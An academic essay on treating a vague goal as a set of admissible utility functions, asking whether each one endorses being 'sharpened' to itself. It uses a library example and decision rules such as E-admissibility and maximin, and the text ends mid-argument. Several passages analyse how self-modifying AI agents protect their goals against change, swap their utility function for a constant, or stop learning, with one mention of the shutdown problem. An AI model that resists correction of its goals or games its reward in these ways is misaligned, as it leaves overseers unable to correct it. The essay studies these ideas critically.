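# Why Every Admissible Precisification of a Vague Goal Endorses Being Sharpened to Itself

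## A vague goal as a set of utility functions

A goal is vague when it settles some choices and leaves others open. "Serve readers well" rules out a library that opens one morning a month, but it does not fix how many loans a quiet reading room is worth. Philosophers and economists often model such a goal as a set of utility functions, which are rules that give every outcome a number, higher for better. Each function represents a *precisification*, one fully precise version of the goal. The set includes every precisification compatible with what the goal already settles. It is called the *admissible set*, written U, and the utility functions in it are its *members*.

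The model gives rise to an argument about agents that can change their own goals. Suppose the library can turn itself into an institution that pursues one member of U and ignores the rest. If we score every institution it might become by that member, the institution that maximises the member comes first or ties for first. The same is true of every other member, so each precisification seems to endorse its own adoption. This might suggest that the library may adopt whichever member it likes, and that every member rules out adopting a goal from outside U. In *Why Not Subagents?*, the essayist John defends the bolder claim that a system with incomplete preferences can give itself more complete ones and do strictly better even by the preferences it started with.

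### Vagueness and precisification

The model is based on *supervaluations*, which van Fraassen (1966) proposed in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* to handle sentences with names that refer to nothing. "Pegasus has a white hind leg" is one such sentence, and it is arguably neither true nor false. Van Fraassen considers every way of assigning truth values to such sentences, and works out compound sentences from each assignment by the usual rules. A supervaluation then keeps only the truth values that all the assignments share. The Pegasus sentence is true on some assignments and false on others, so it still has no truth value. But "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he does not" is true on every assignment, so the supervaluation makes it true.

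Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, applies the same device to vagueness, which Fine describes as a deficiency of meaning. In one of Fine's examples, the invented word "nice" applies to every number above 15, does not apply to any number below 13, and has no further meaning, so 13, 14 and 15 are borderline cases. A precisification decides whether each of them is nice, and a sentence containing the word is true if it is true on every way of making the word completely precise.

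An admissible precisification must extend a word's meaning without changing it. Deciding that 14 is nice sharpens the word, but deciding that 16 is not nice changes what it means. Likewise, an admissible precisification of a goal must make that goal more precise without replacing it with another.

Precisifications must also respect the connections between borderline matters. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is unsettled, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the boundaries makes the blob both colors. The parts of both sentences are equally unsettled, so a theory that computes the status of a sentence from the status of its parts must give both sentences the same status. Fine uses this against theories on which truth comes in degrees. Such theories still have defenders,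 and *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007) surveys both fuzzy sets and supervaluations as models of failed comparison. The set model of goals is supervaluationist, since each member of the set is a complete and internally consistent ranking.

### From vague words to unsettled values

Which is more impressive, Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge? Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, thinks the question has no determinate answer, because several factors count and nothing fixes their weights. Choices between careers can have the same structure. Compare an adventurous job with a secure one, and vary the secure job's income. At a very high income the secure job is better and at a very low one it is worse, but for some stretch in between neither answer may be right. A supervaluationist takes that stretch to be vagueness in "better than": some acceptable weightings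 put the secure job ahead and others the adventurous one. (Broome's word for a complete weighting is "sharpening". Here a weighting is a precisification, and *sharpening* means something an agent does, as explained below.)

One could also hold that in the middle stretch definitely neither job is better, and that they are not equally good either. Broome calls this hard indeterminacy and rejects it. The original argument against it relied on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better. In the later chapter *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts that this principle is not always true, because of a counterexample from Luke Elson. Elson prefers to holiday in large countries and has no other preference about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So it is false that Ireland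 is the better destination, but not false that France is, and the principle implies that France is definitely better. France would then have to be definitely large, which it is not. Broome still thinks vagueness gives the better account, partly because it explains how one option can gradually come closer to being better than another.

This dispute has some bearing on self-endorsement. If the indeterminacy is vagueness, each member of U is a candidate for what the goal could mean. If it is hard, a set of functions may still reproduce the agent's preferences, but each function is closer to being just part of a way of representing those preferences, and it is less obvious why its recommendation should matter.

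Economists came to sets of utility functions by another route. The classical theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern derives a single utility function from axioms about preference, and the completeness axiom demands that an agent can compare any two alternatives. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that does without it. Two years later Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, withdrew one theorem as it stood and showed that it does hold when a finite number of linear functions define the preference order. In its later form the central result is easy to state. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive and continuous, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes their order. The preferences may have holes in them. Then there is a set U of utility functions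 such that, for any lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the average value of u under p, weighted by probability. Complete preferences are the special case in which one function is enough. The result says less about the members than one might hope. Whatever all of them agree on, their weighted averages agree on too, so preferences alone cannot reveal whether an average belongs to U itself or only to its *convex hull*, which is U together with all such averages.

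*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) adopts Aumann's view that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. It extends representation by a set of utility functions to quantum settings, where the set is in general uncountable. Amartya Sen defended incomplete rankings in social choice theory, arguing that people can reach practical conclusions without agreeing on everything. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) combines Sen's argument with representation by several utility functions, for problems such as pandemic response where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

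Isaac Levi's version is the closest to what the argument needs. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) describes an agent's values by a set of "permissible" utility functions, those the agent has not ruled out as standards for evaluating options. Levi distinguishes an agent who has a single definite standard but cannot identify it from one who may know their own mind and still recognise several standards as permissible. He draws this distinction mainly about probabilities but allows for unsettled utilities as well. A vague goal, in the sense used here, belongs to the second kind of agent. However long the library's trustees study the phrase "serve readers well", they will not find a single utility function that it stood for all along.

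### The library

Suppose the library's goal has just two precisifications. The function u1 is the number of loans per year, and u2 is the number of hours of study in the building per year, both in tens of thousands. A *policy* is a complete plan for running the library, including its opening hours, purchases and use of rooms. Five policies are available.

| Policy | u1 (loans) | u2 (hours of study) | Which future library takes it |
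|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | the u1-maximiser; one with an outside goal, by coincidence |
| B | 0 | 10 | the u2-maximiser |
| C | 7 | 7 | the maximiser of the equal-weight average; the library that keeps its goal vague |
| D | 4 | 4 | one with a second outside goal |
| F | 9 | 2 | one with a third outside goal |

Policy A uses every room for lending, and B uses them all for desks. C is a cautious mixture of the two, D is a worse mixture than C, and F is mostly lending with a few desks.

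The table treats the results of each policy as certain. When they are uncertain, *expected utility* replaces utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and its expected utility is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the outcome in that state. If the trustees toss a coin between A and B, for example, the expected score is 5 under both u1 and u2, and both rank C above the coin toss. Throughout, the probabilities are the same for every member of the set, and only the utilities differ.

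A *unanimous preference* exists when every member ranks one option strictly above another. The five policies form ten pairs, and the only unanimous preference is for C over D, which score 7 and 4 on both measures. In each of the other nine pairs, the members' rankings conflict. This is a *preference gap*, and the library then neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. A and C have such a gap, so on Fine's account "A is better than C" is neither true nor false. "One of A and C is better than the other" is still true, because every member ranks one above the other.

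A gap in someone's preferences differs from indifference, though the two are easily confused. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, tell them apart by making one option slightly better or worse. Someone who cannot choose between a picnic and bowling learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. If the two outings had been exactly equal in value, the person would now prefer bowling, but many people would feel no more decided than before. The library's case is similar. If A improves from (10, 0) to (10.1, 0.1), u2 still ranks C far above it, so the gap remains. Forced choices hide this difference. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look less than fully rational to an observer who expects complete preferences, because they may choose one option today and the other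 tomorrow.

The sizes of the numbers a utility function assigns matter as well as their order. Levi compares two versions of a choice between two bets and refusing both. One bet wins if the first of two rival hypotheses is true, and the other wins if the second is true. In the first version, each bet wins $55 or loses $45. In the second, each wins $45 or loses $55. If every probability for the hypotheses is permissible, no option beats another on all of them, so the three options are unranked against each other in both versions. At even odds, however, each bet is worth $5 in the first version and minus $5 in the second, while refusing is worth nothing. Only some decision rules are sensitive to that difference.

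A utility function has no natural scale, because multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change how it ranks lotteries. But multiplying only one of two functions can change which option has the highest average. With the units in the table, C averages 7, F 5.5 and A 5. If the numbers for loans are tripled, A averages 15 and C 14, so the maximiser of the average would switch from C to A, even though u1 still ranks everything as before. The equal-weight average therefore depends on the choice of units as well as on the two measures, and the units in the table are part of the example.

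### What the library could become

The trustees can now rewrite the charter. The library that operates under the new charter is the *successor*, the future self or replacement agent that the present agent can choose to become. *Sharpening* means becoming a successor that maximises one member of U and ignores the rest. The trustees can do this in two ways, one leading to A and the other to B. If U had three or more members, they could also drop some and keep several, which would be a *partial sharpening*. *Replacement* means becoming a successor that maximises a function outside U. Becoming a successor that maximises the equal-weight average counts as sharpening only if that average is a member of U, which it is not here because U contains only u1 and u2.

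Three other goals lie outside U on any reading. A charter to spend as little as possible might lead to D, and one to get into the newspapers might lead to F. A charter to collect as much as possible in late fines might lead to A, since a library with more loans has more late books. The successor with this last goal does exactly what the u1-maximiser does, but for a reason unrelated to serving readers.

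The trustees can also leave the charter alone, and the example assumes that they would then follow C. This is natural for a cautious board, but it has to be assumed because there are preference gaps between C and A and between C and B, and U alone does not close them.

Each member scores a successor by what that successor would do. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2025 paper on AI agents whose developers may later change the agents' goals, similarly defines the best policy for a goal by assuming that the agent will pursue the new goal once its goal changes. So u1 gives the u2-maximiser a score of 0, the number of loans under B, however highly u2 scores B. From best to worst, u1 ranks the policies A, F, C, D, B, and u2 ranks them B, C, D, F, A. *Self-endorsement* is the claim that each member ranks the successor that maximises it at least as high as any other. This holds for both members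 in the table, but the general proof needs conditions that are simply assumed there.

It is much less clear whether the trustees may become either maximiser merely because the u1-maximiser scores 10 by u1 and the u2-maximiser scores 10 by u2. Each gives up everything that counts under the other function, and the trustees could have kept C. It is also not obvious that u1 and u2 together rule out the three outside goals. Both rank D below C, but u1 ranks F above C, and it gives the library that aims to collect late fines the same score as the u1-maximiser, since both choose A.

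## Why each utility function prefers a successor that maximises it alone

Each member in the library table ranks its own maximiser first, and this does not depend on the numbers in the table. Let u be any utility function, π(s) the policy that a successor s follows, and V_u(π) the expected value of u when the library follows policy π. The proof needs two conditions.

1. A successor matters to u only through its policy, so u gives s the score V_u(π(s)).
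2. The u-maximiser, written s_u, follows a u-best policy: V_u(π(s_u)) ≥ V_u(π) for every policy π that some available successor would follow.

Any successor s scores V_u(π(s)). By the second condition, this is at most V_u(π(s_u)), the score of the u-maximiser s_u. So no successor scores higher by u than s_u.

Pursuing a second measure as well as u cannot raise the library's score by u, because maximising u alone already selects a policy with the highest possible u score. For example, the maximiser of the equal-weight average chooses C and scores 7 by u1, while the u1-maximiser scores 10. Ties are possible, as with the library that collects late fines.

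The proof does not require u to belong to the admissible set. Self-endorsement is a general fact about maximising, so the function that counts late fines also ranks its own maximiser first. The set model adds only that several functions have this property at once while ranking different successors first.

### Goal preservation

The reasoning comes from work on artificial agents that can rewrite themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and that almost all such systems will then protect those functions from modification.

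Two examples from Omohundro's website show how different these tendencies are. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a chess player also has to play checkers and needs some way to weigh one game against the other, which a utility function supplies. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a robot's utility function covers only chess, and the robot resists a change that would add checkers because it would then play less chess. The proof explains why the robot resists. It is much less help to the chess player, which is in the library's position, because whichever weights the player adopts, it will afterwards have the same reason to protect them.

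In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an agent's tendency to protect its final goals "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. The argument covers only final goals. A library whose final goal is more loans can scrap its plan for a mobile van if the van turns out to be useless, without changing that goal.

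Bostrom allows for exceptions, but some statements of the argument do not. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Totschnig, says that an entity whose only aim is to maximise its utility function will never choose an action that it can predict would alter that function. "Never" is too strong even where both conditions of the proof hold, because a library that maximises loans could switch to the late-fines charter without losing any loans.

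### What Everitt and colleagues prove

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. At each step, their agent acts in the world, receives an observation and collects some utility. Each step of delay multiplies the value of utility by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. As part of each action, the agent also selects the policy or utility function that will govern its next step. It can make any modification at any time. Real agents are more limited, but an agent that would decline to misuse unlimited powers would also decline to misuse smaller ones.

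The central result concerns agents that Everitt and colleagues call *realistic*. A realistic agent values an action as follows:

value of the action = E[u_now + γ × (value, still by u_now, of what the successor will go on to do)].

If the agent's initial policy is optimal by this measure, every later policy the agent adopts chooses actions exactly as good, by the original utility function, as those the initial policy would have chosen. Installing a successor that would act worse by that function after some observation has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the current policy, because the model gives every observation a positive probability. An optimal agent therefore does not install such a successor, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

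Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy leaves itself alone. Under the stronger theorem, all optimal policies do so, apart from harmless changes such as faster computation. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent reaches. A successor may have terrible plans for situations that never arise, which matters when other people react to those plans.

The theorem assumes that the agent judges the future by its current utility function, that it foresees how a modification will change its behaviour, and that utility does not depend on the modification itself. The model does not include vague goals, but the scores in the library table depend on the same assumptions, so we can drop them one at a time and see how this affects self-endorsement.

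### Dropping the assumptions

Everitt and colleagues call an agent *hedonistic* if it scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have at that step. Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1. Doing so earns the highest possible hedonistic value, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), however badly the program then plays. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because a future self that is satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

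Self-endorsement is informative only because one fixed function scores all the candidates. If the trustees instead scored successors in the hedonistic way, each by its own standard, the u1-maximiser and the u2-maximiser would both get 10, and a charter that awarded 100 points to every outcome would beat them. Tripling the units for loans would put the u1-maximiser ahead of the u2-maximiser for no good reason.

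Judging by the current function also has a drawback. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a realistic agent is supposed to learn its utility function over time, and the function actually changes as it learns, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. Similarly, a library that has sharpened its goal to u1 has no reason to act on a survey showing that readers would rather have desks.

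Everitt and colleagues prove that an *ignorant* agent, one that does not foresee the effects of modification, gives every modification the same value because it expects to behave the same way regardless. If the trustees believe that the staff will stick to C whatever the charter says, they will score every charter 7 by u1. That includes the charter to spend as little as possible, which in fact leads to D and a score of 4. The u1-maximiser still ties for first, so self-endorsement is true in the trustees' estimates, but they might ruin the library by picking a charter at random.

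The remaining assumption fails when an agent has goals about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion. Suppose one precisification of the library's goal gives a point for every 10,000 loans and 4 extra points if the library values quiet study for its own sake. A successor that maximises this function chooses A and scores 10. It gets no extra points because it cares about the reward for valuing study, not about study itself. A library that keeps its vague goal chooses C and scores 11, with 7 points for loans and 4 for valuing study for its own sake. The function therefore ranks the successor with the vague goal above its own maximiser.

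If the maximiser can rewrite its charter the next day without losing any points, it collects the 4 points, becomes the same kind of library and ties at 11, so self-endorsement holds again. The failure therefore requires a charter that is hard to change twice. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by defining utility over what happens in the world, excluding any record of modifications. Their agents therefore preserve their goals even without a special penalty for changing them.

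The second condition of the proof is a more practical weakness in self-endorsement, because a successor that tries to maximise u may be bad at it. A library devoted to loans might fill its shelves with fashionable thrillers, lose its regular borrowers when the fashion passes, and end up lending 6. The library that wants to appear in the newspapers chooses F and lends 9. The function u1 then ranks the publicity-seeking library above the one trying to maximise u1. Derek Parfit argues similarly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people who always try to do what is best for themselves may fare worse than people with other desires.

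We could save the theorem by defining a u-maximiser so that something counts as one only if it succeeds. The term *sharpening* already works that way. But then the trustees may have no way to sharpen, because writing "maximise loans" into a charter does not guarantee that anyone does. Bostrom also notes that an agent may have reason to drop part of its utility function if storing and processing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. A simpler successor could then do better even by the original function.

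### A rival who reads the charter

So far, changing the charter has affected the world only through what the library does, but other people may also react to the goal itself. Suppose the town museum wants part of the library's building and can sue for it. If the library concedes, the museum gains a wing cheaply, but if the library fights, both lose a lot of money. The museum reads the library's charter, which the trustees cannot change again, and sues only if it expects the library to concede.

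A u1-maximiser facing a lawsuit keeps 3 in loans if it concedes and 1 if it fights, so it concedes. The u2-maximiser reasons the same way about hours of study. A third charter values never giving up space above all else. The library under it runs much like C but spends part of its budget on lawyers.

| Charter | Response to a lawsuit | Does the museum sue? | Result (u1, u2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise u1 | Concede | Yes | (3, 0) |
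| Maximise u2 | Concede | Yes | (0, 3) |
| Never concede | Fight, and end at (1, 1) | No | (5, 5) |

The third library scores 5 under both u1 and u2. The u1-maximiser scores 3 under u1, and the u2-maximiser scores 3 under u2. Self-endorsement therefore fails for both members of U, since each ranks a goal from outside U above its own sharpening.

The definition of a policy determines which part of the proof fails. If a policy lists only what the library does in the situations it meets, the museum's behaviour depends on the charter as well as on the policy, so the first condition fails. If a policy also includes what the library would do if the museum sued, the museum reacts to the policy, and the first condition holds. But the u1-best policy then includes a readiness to fight a lawsuit, and a library that picks the best option for loans at every moment will not fight once the lawsuit arrives.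 The second condition fails because this library does not follow the u1-best policy.

This does not contradict the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. They assume that the agent's observations do not depend on its self-modifications, and they describe this assumption as mainly technical and as reasonable when the agent's internals have some integrity. It is not reasonable for an institution with a public charter, because the arrival of a lawsuit is an observation that depends on the charter. The theorem is also limited to situations the agent actually reaches. The third library's plan to fight is bad by both u1 and u2, but the library never has to carry it out because the plan keeps the museum away.

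A library that maximises loans might try to deter the museum just by resolving to fight. Bostrom remarks, about another case, that an agent can sometimes get the benefits of a new goal by always acting as if it had that goal. Here, that works only if the museum believes the resolution. A public bond that the library forfeits by conceding might be convincing enough, and the library could then deter the museum while keeping u1. The example therefore assumes that changing its goal is the only credible commitment available to the library, or at least the least burdensome.

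It also assumes that the museum reads charters well. Let e be the probability that it mistakes a library that would concede for one that would fight, or the reverse. The third library, which never concedes, then has an expected score of 5(1 − e) + 1e = 5 − 4e by u1. The u1-maximiser scores 3 when the museum sues and 10 when it does not, for an average of 3(1 − e) + 10e = 3 + 7e. The third library scores higher only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. Above that rate, u1 ranks its own maximiser higher.

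Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made commitments of this kind central to the theory of bargaining. A negotiator who visibly cannot back down may do better than one who can, and a negotiator can do this by handing the decision to someone whose known motives make the threat believable. In an extreme version from Parfit, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber gains nothing by making them. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The library does not have to go that far, since valuing its space above everything is a coherent goal, though a peculiar one.

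Economists study the same structure in business under the name strategic delegation. In models that John Vickers and, separately, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed in the 1980s, owners who care only about profit can gain by hiring managers who care about something else, such as sales. Suppose two firms make the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the two firms' total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm instead openly hires a manager so keen on sales that the firm will make 6 units, the other firm does best to cut back to 3. The first firm then earns 6 × (12 − 9) = 18, which is more than it earned with a manager who maximised profit.

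The advantage may not last if the other side can do the same. When both owners choose the weight on sales that suits them best, each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, less than the 16 it would earn if both had ordinary managers. The museum could also write a charter that forces it to sue no matter what. The library that never concedes would then end at (1, 1), and u1 would again rank its own maximiser higher, at 3.

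A recognised exception to goal preservation is when an agent has reason to change its goals because of how others will react. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal. People may also have preferences about an agent's goals, which gives the agent a reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. Self-Aware Systems mentions a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that accepts new goals, which keep part of its old ones, to avoid destruction. It calls situations in which systems want to change their utility functions "rare and artificial". That may be true of a chess robot, but firms and public institutions regularly negotiate with people who know what they want.

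### Partial sharpening

The proof also does not cover a successor that keeps several members of the admissible set. Removing some members does not always benefit those that remain, even though each then competes with fewer others.

Suppose U has three members, u1, u2 and u3, where u3 might measure how well the library serves children. The library can choose policy P, which scores (6, 5, 5), or policy Q, which scores (5.5, 9, 0). It follows a worst-case rule, picking the policy whose lowest score from any member is highest.

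| Members that the successor keeps | Lowest score of P | Lowest score of Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1, u2, u3 | 5 | 0 | P |
| u1, u2 | 5 | 5.5 | Q |
| u1 | 6 | 5.5 | P |

With the full set, the library picks P. If it drops u3, it picks Q, which u1 ranks below P. So u1 ranks the successor that acts on u1 and u2 below the one that acts on all three, even though u1 belongs to the smaller set. The library had avoided Q because of u3. Without u3, it rejects P because of the lower score u2 gives P. The high score u2 gives Q does not itself help Q, because the rule uses only the minimum.

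This can happen to a library that sharpens its goal in stages. Going straight from the full set to u1 loses nothing as measured by u1, since the library chooses P under both. If it drops u3 first and u2 later, it follows Q in between. If the trustees stop halfway, or if Q involves something irreversible such as selling the children's wing, the outcome scores permanently lower on u1.

The reversal does not depend on the worst-case rule's caution, because averaging produces it too. With all three members, P averages about 5.3 and Q about 4.8, so the library picks P. With only u1 and u2, P averages 5.5 and Q 7.25, so it picks Q. Like the earlier average of loans and hours, both rules compare numbers across members and so depend on the choice of units, but the reversal is easy to produce.

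Partial sharpening has a much weaker guarantee than self-endorsement. Under the worst-case rule, the new policy scores at least as high as the old one by at least one member that the successor keeps. If it scored lower by every kept member, it would score lower by the one that gave the old policy its lowest score. Its own lowest score would then be below the old policy's, and the rule would have stayed with the old policy. Averaging gives the same guarantee, since a policy that scores lower by every kept member also has a lower average. In the example, the member that gains is u2, whose score rises from 5 to 9.

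Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a related point about agents with several final goals. Self-preservation may help with one of those goals without helping with the whole set, because it may hinder others. Drawing a conclusion about the agent requires knowing its goals and how it balances them. Similarly, the result of partial sharpening depends on the rule the successor uses to combine its remaining utility functions.

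### The timing objection

Besides describing how a utility function ranks successors, Omohundro and Bostrom conclude that rational agents will tend to keep their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler reject this conclusion in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. They say that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

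The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rationality, instrumental* (2012) illustrates the ordinary idea with someone who decides to give up smoking. This person would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and to spend less time around smokers. It is less obvious whether letting the decision itself lapse would be irrational.

Southan posted *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, where a critic tests it on a simplified version of one of the paper's cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. She does not press it. She paints on the first day, when she has the goal, and does not paint on the second, when she no longer has it. So she never neglects the painting while she still wants to paint.

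The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and can see that she won't get one. Southan and colleagues anticipate this "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure now that one will lack the means later. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has that goal when the failure occurs. The critic answers that someone is means-irrational for failing to take a necessary means, not for failing to achieve the goal, and that Marian fails to take the means on the first day.

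The critic seems to be right. Consider a father who wants his daughter to finish university after his death, and who tears up the will that would pay for it. Her studies end only when he is dead and has no goals, so he never fails to achieve a goal he has at the time of the failure. Still, tearing up the will is clearly irrational given what he wants. Southan and colleagues could agree, since their exception covers only the goal itself and a will is an ordinary means. But the timing is the same in both cases, so it cannot be what excuses Marian.

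Southan says in the discussion that timing turned out not to be the real issue, and that the argument changed during revision while the title stayed. The remaining defence is about what having a goal requires. On the wide-scope view, instrumental rationality requires a person either to take the necessary means or to give up the end, so someone who gives up the end has done nothing wrong. This is plausible for a smoker who thinks again and decides to go on smoking. It fits Marian less well, because she still has the end for the rest of the first day while she leaves the button alone.

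According to the objection, there is also no moment at which the agent is irrational. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Someone who always means to write a book but spends every day on something else might be an example. If Tenenbaum is right, the lack of an irrational moment does not show that Marian is rational. But the would-be writer has the same end throughout, unlike Marian, so the view would need to be extended to cover her.

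Another participant in the discussion cites theorems by Everitt and colleagues, which show that an agent will keep its goal if it looks ahead and judges the future by that goal. The participant argues that Southan and colleagues must be giving up one of those two assumptions. Southan denies this, because the agent could judge the future by its current goal and still hold that a failure is irrelevant in a future where it no longer has that goal.

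In another case from the discussion, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. If her utility function counts every refusal as a failure, keeping the goal leads to no failures and abandoning it leads to one. If it counts only refusals made while she has the goal, both choices lead to no failures, so she may do either. On the second reading, her utility depends on which goals she has, as in the example of the library that got extra points for valuing study.

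Even then, the conclusion depends on what her function counts. Suppose it counts slices eaten while she has the goal, instead of slices refused. Keeping the goal now scores 1 and abandoning it scores 0, so she should keep it. Abandonment is neutral only for goals of avoiding failure that lapse when the agent loses interest in them. Some people may well have such goals, but it is harder to believe that every final goal has this form. The timing objection therefore looks weak as a general claim about means-rationality, though it does show that the usual argument assumes a particular idea of what a goal is.

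Thorstad lists the paper as a challenge to the argument from instrumental convergence but does not assess it, and criticises the argument on other grounds. Southan grants that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and says that the paper makes no prediction about what agents will do. This does not undermine self-endorsement, because u1 counts loans and u2 counts hours of study whether or not future trustees care about them. A charter that leads to fewer loans therefore scores lower by u1. If Southan and colleagues are right, the trustees could adopt such a charter without being means-irrational, whether it serves u2 or comes from outside U.

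## Which sharpenings the decision rules permit

Self-endorsement leaves the library's trustees with conflicting rankings, because each admissible precisification of their goal ranks a different successor first. The trustees need a decision rule to determine from all these rankings which options are permissible.

Suppose they have three possible successors, leaving aside for now the option of keeping the charter as it is. The u1-maximiser follows policy A, which scores 10 by u1 and 0 by u2. The u2-maximiser follows policy B, which scores 0 by u1 and 10 by u2. The maximiser of the equal-weight average follows policy C, which scores 7 by both.

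Most of the rules come from research on uncertain beliefs, where an agent has one utility function and a set of probability functions, but the library has a set of utility functions and one probability function. *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (Williams 2016) supports applying the same ideas to values by arguing that a choice between conflicting values is a choice under indeterminacy. The definitions carry over easily, but applying some of the rules to values creates a problem with units that doesn't arise for beliefs.

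The meaning of "permissible" also matters. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, contrasts a strong reading, on which all the permissible options are equally good, with a weak reading, on which the rule merely does not exclude them. A vegetarian who crosses the meat dishes off a menu treats the remaining dishes as permissible in the weak sense, since she has not decided that they are equally good.

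### Five rules and three successors

Isaac Levi's *E-admissibility* permits an option if at least one member ranks it best among all those available. It permits A because u1 ranks it best, and B because u2 does. It rejects C because u1 ranks A higher and u2 ranks B higher.

*Maximality*, which Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley developed, permits every option that is not dominated. An option is dominated if a single alternative beats it according to both u1 and u2. A beats C only according to u1, and B beats C only according to u2, so C is permissible. A and B are also permissible, because neither is dominated.

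*Maximin*, the worst-case rule from the three-member example, ranks options by their lowest score. That score is 0 for A and B and 7 for C, so only C is permissible.

*Minimax regret* compares shortfalls. The regret of an option x by a member u is the best score available by u minus the score of x:

greatest regret of x = the largest value, over all u in U, of [max_y u(y) − u(x)].

The rule permits the option whose greatest regret is smallest. A's regret is 0 under u1, but it falls 10 short of B under u2, so its greatest regret is 10. B's greatest regret is also 10, because it falls 10 short of A under u1. C falls 3 short under each measure, so its greatest regret is 3 and the rule permits only C.

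The *supervaluationist rule* treats "A is permissible" as a vague sentence. Rinard (2015), in *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities*, proposes that an act is determinately permissible if every function in the set makes it permissible, determinately impermissible if none does, and indeterminate if only some do. For a single utility function, an act is permissible when no available act scores higher. A is best by u1 but not by u2, and B is best by u2 but not by u1, so it is indeterminate whether A is permissible and indeterminate whether B is. C is best by neither, so it is determinately impermissible. "Either A or B is permissible" is still true on both precisifications, just as Fine's blob can be determinately pink or red without being determinately pink or determinately red.

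| Rule | u1-maximiser (10, 0) | u2-maximiser (0, 10) | Equal-weight maximiser (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Maximality | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Maximin | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Minimax regret | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Supervaluationist | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Determinately impermissible |

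*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) uses a similar menu to show how three of these rules differ. One bet pays 1 if a certain state occurs, another pays 1 if it does not, and a safe option pays 0.4 either way. The probability of the state may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. E-admissibility permits only the two bets, maximality permits all three options, and maximin permits only the safe one.

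Their safe option is weaker than C. At even odds each bet is worth 0.5, so the safe option is not the best even there. C has the highest equal-weight average of the three successors, so it would be E-admissible if that average belonged to U. Whether it does depends on the goal, not on the decision rule.

### From endorsement to permission

The table's verdicts on sharpening under E-admissibility and maximality hold for any admissible set. An option is E-admissible if at least one member of the set ranks it best. Where self-endorsement holds, each member ranks its own maximiser best, so every sharpening is E-admissible.

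Every sharpening is also maximal, because every E-admissible option is maximal. If some member u ranks x best, then u ranks no alternative strictly above x. An alternative dominates x only if every member ranks it strictly above x, so nothing dominates x.

The converse is false, as C shows. The two definitions differ in the order of their quantifiers:

- x is E-admissible if there is a member u such that, for every alternative y, u(x) ≥ u(y).
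- x is maximal if, for every alternative y, there is a member u such that u(x) ≥ u(y).

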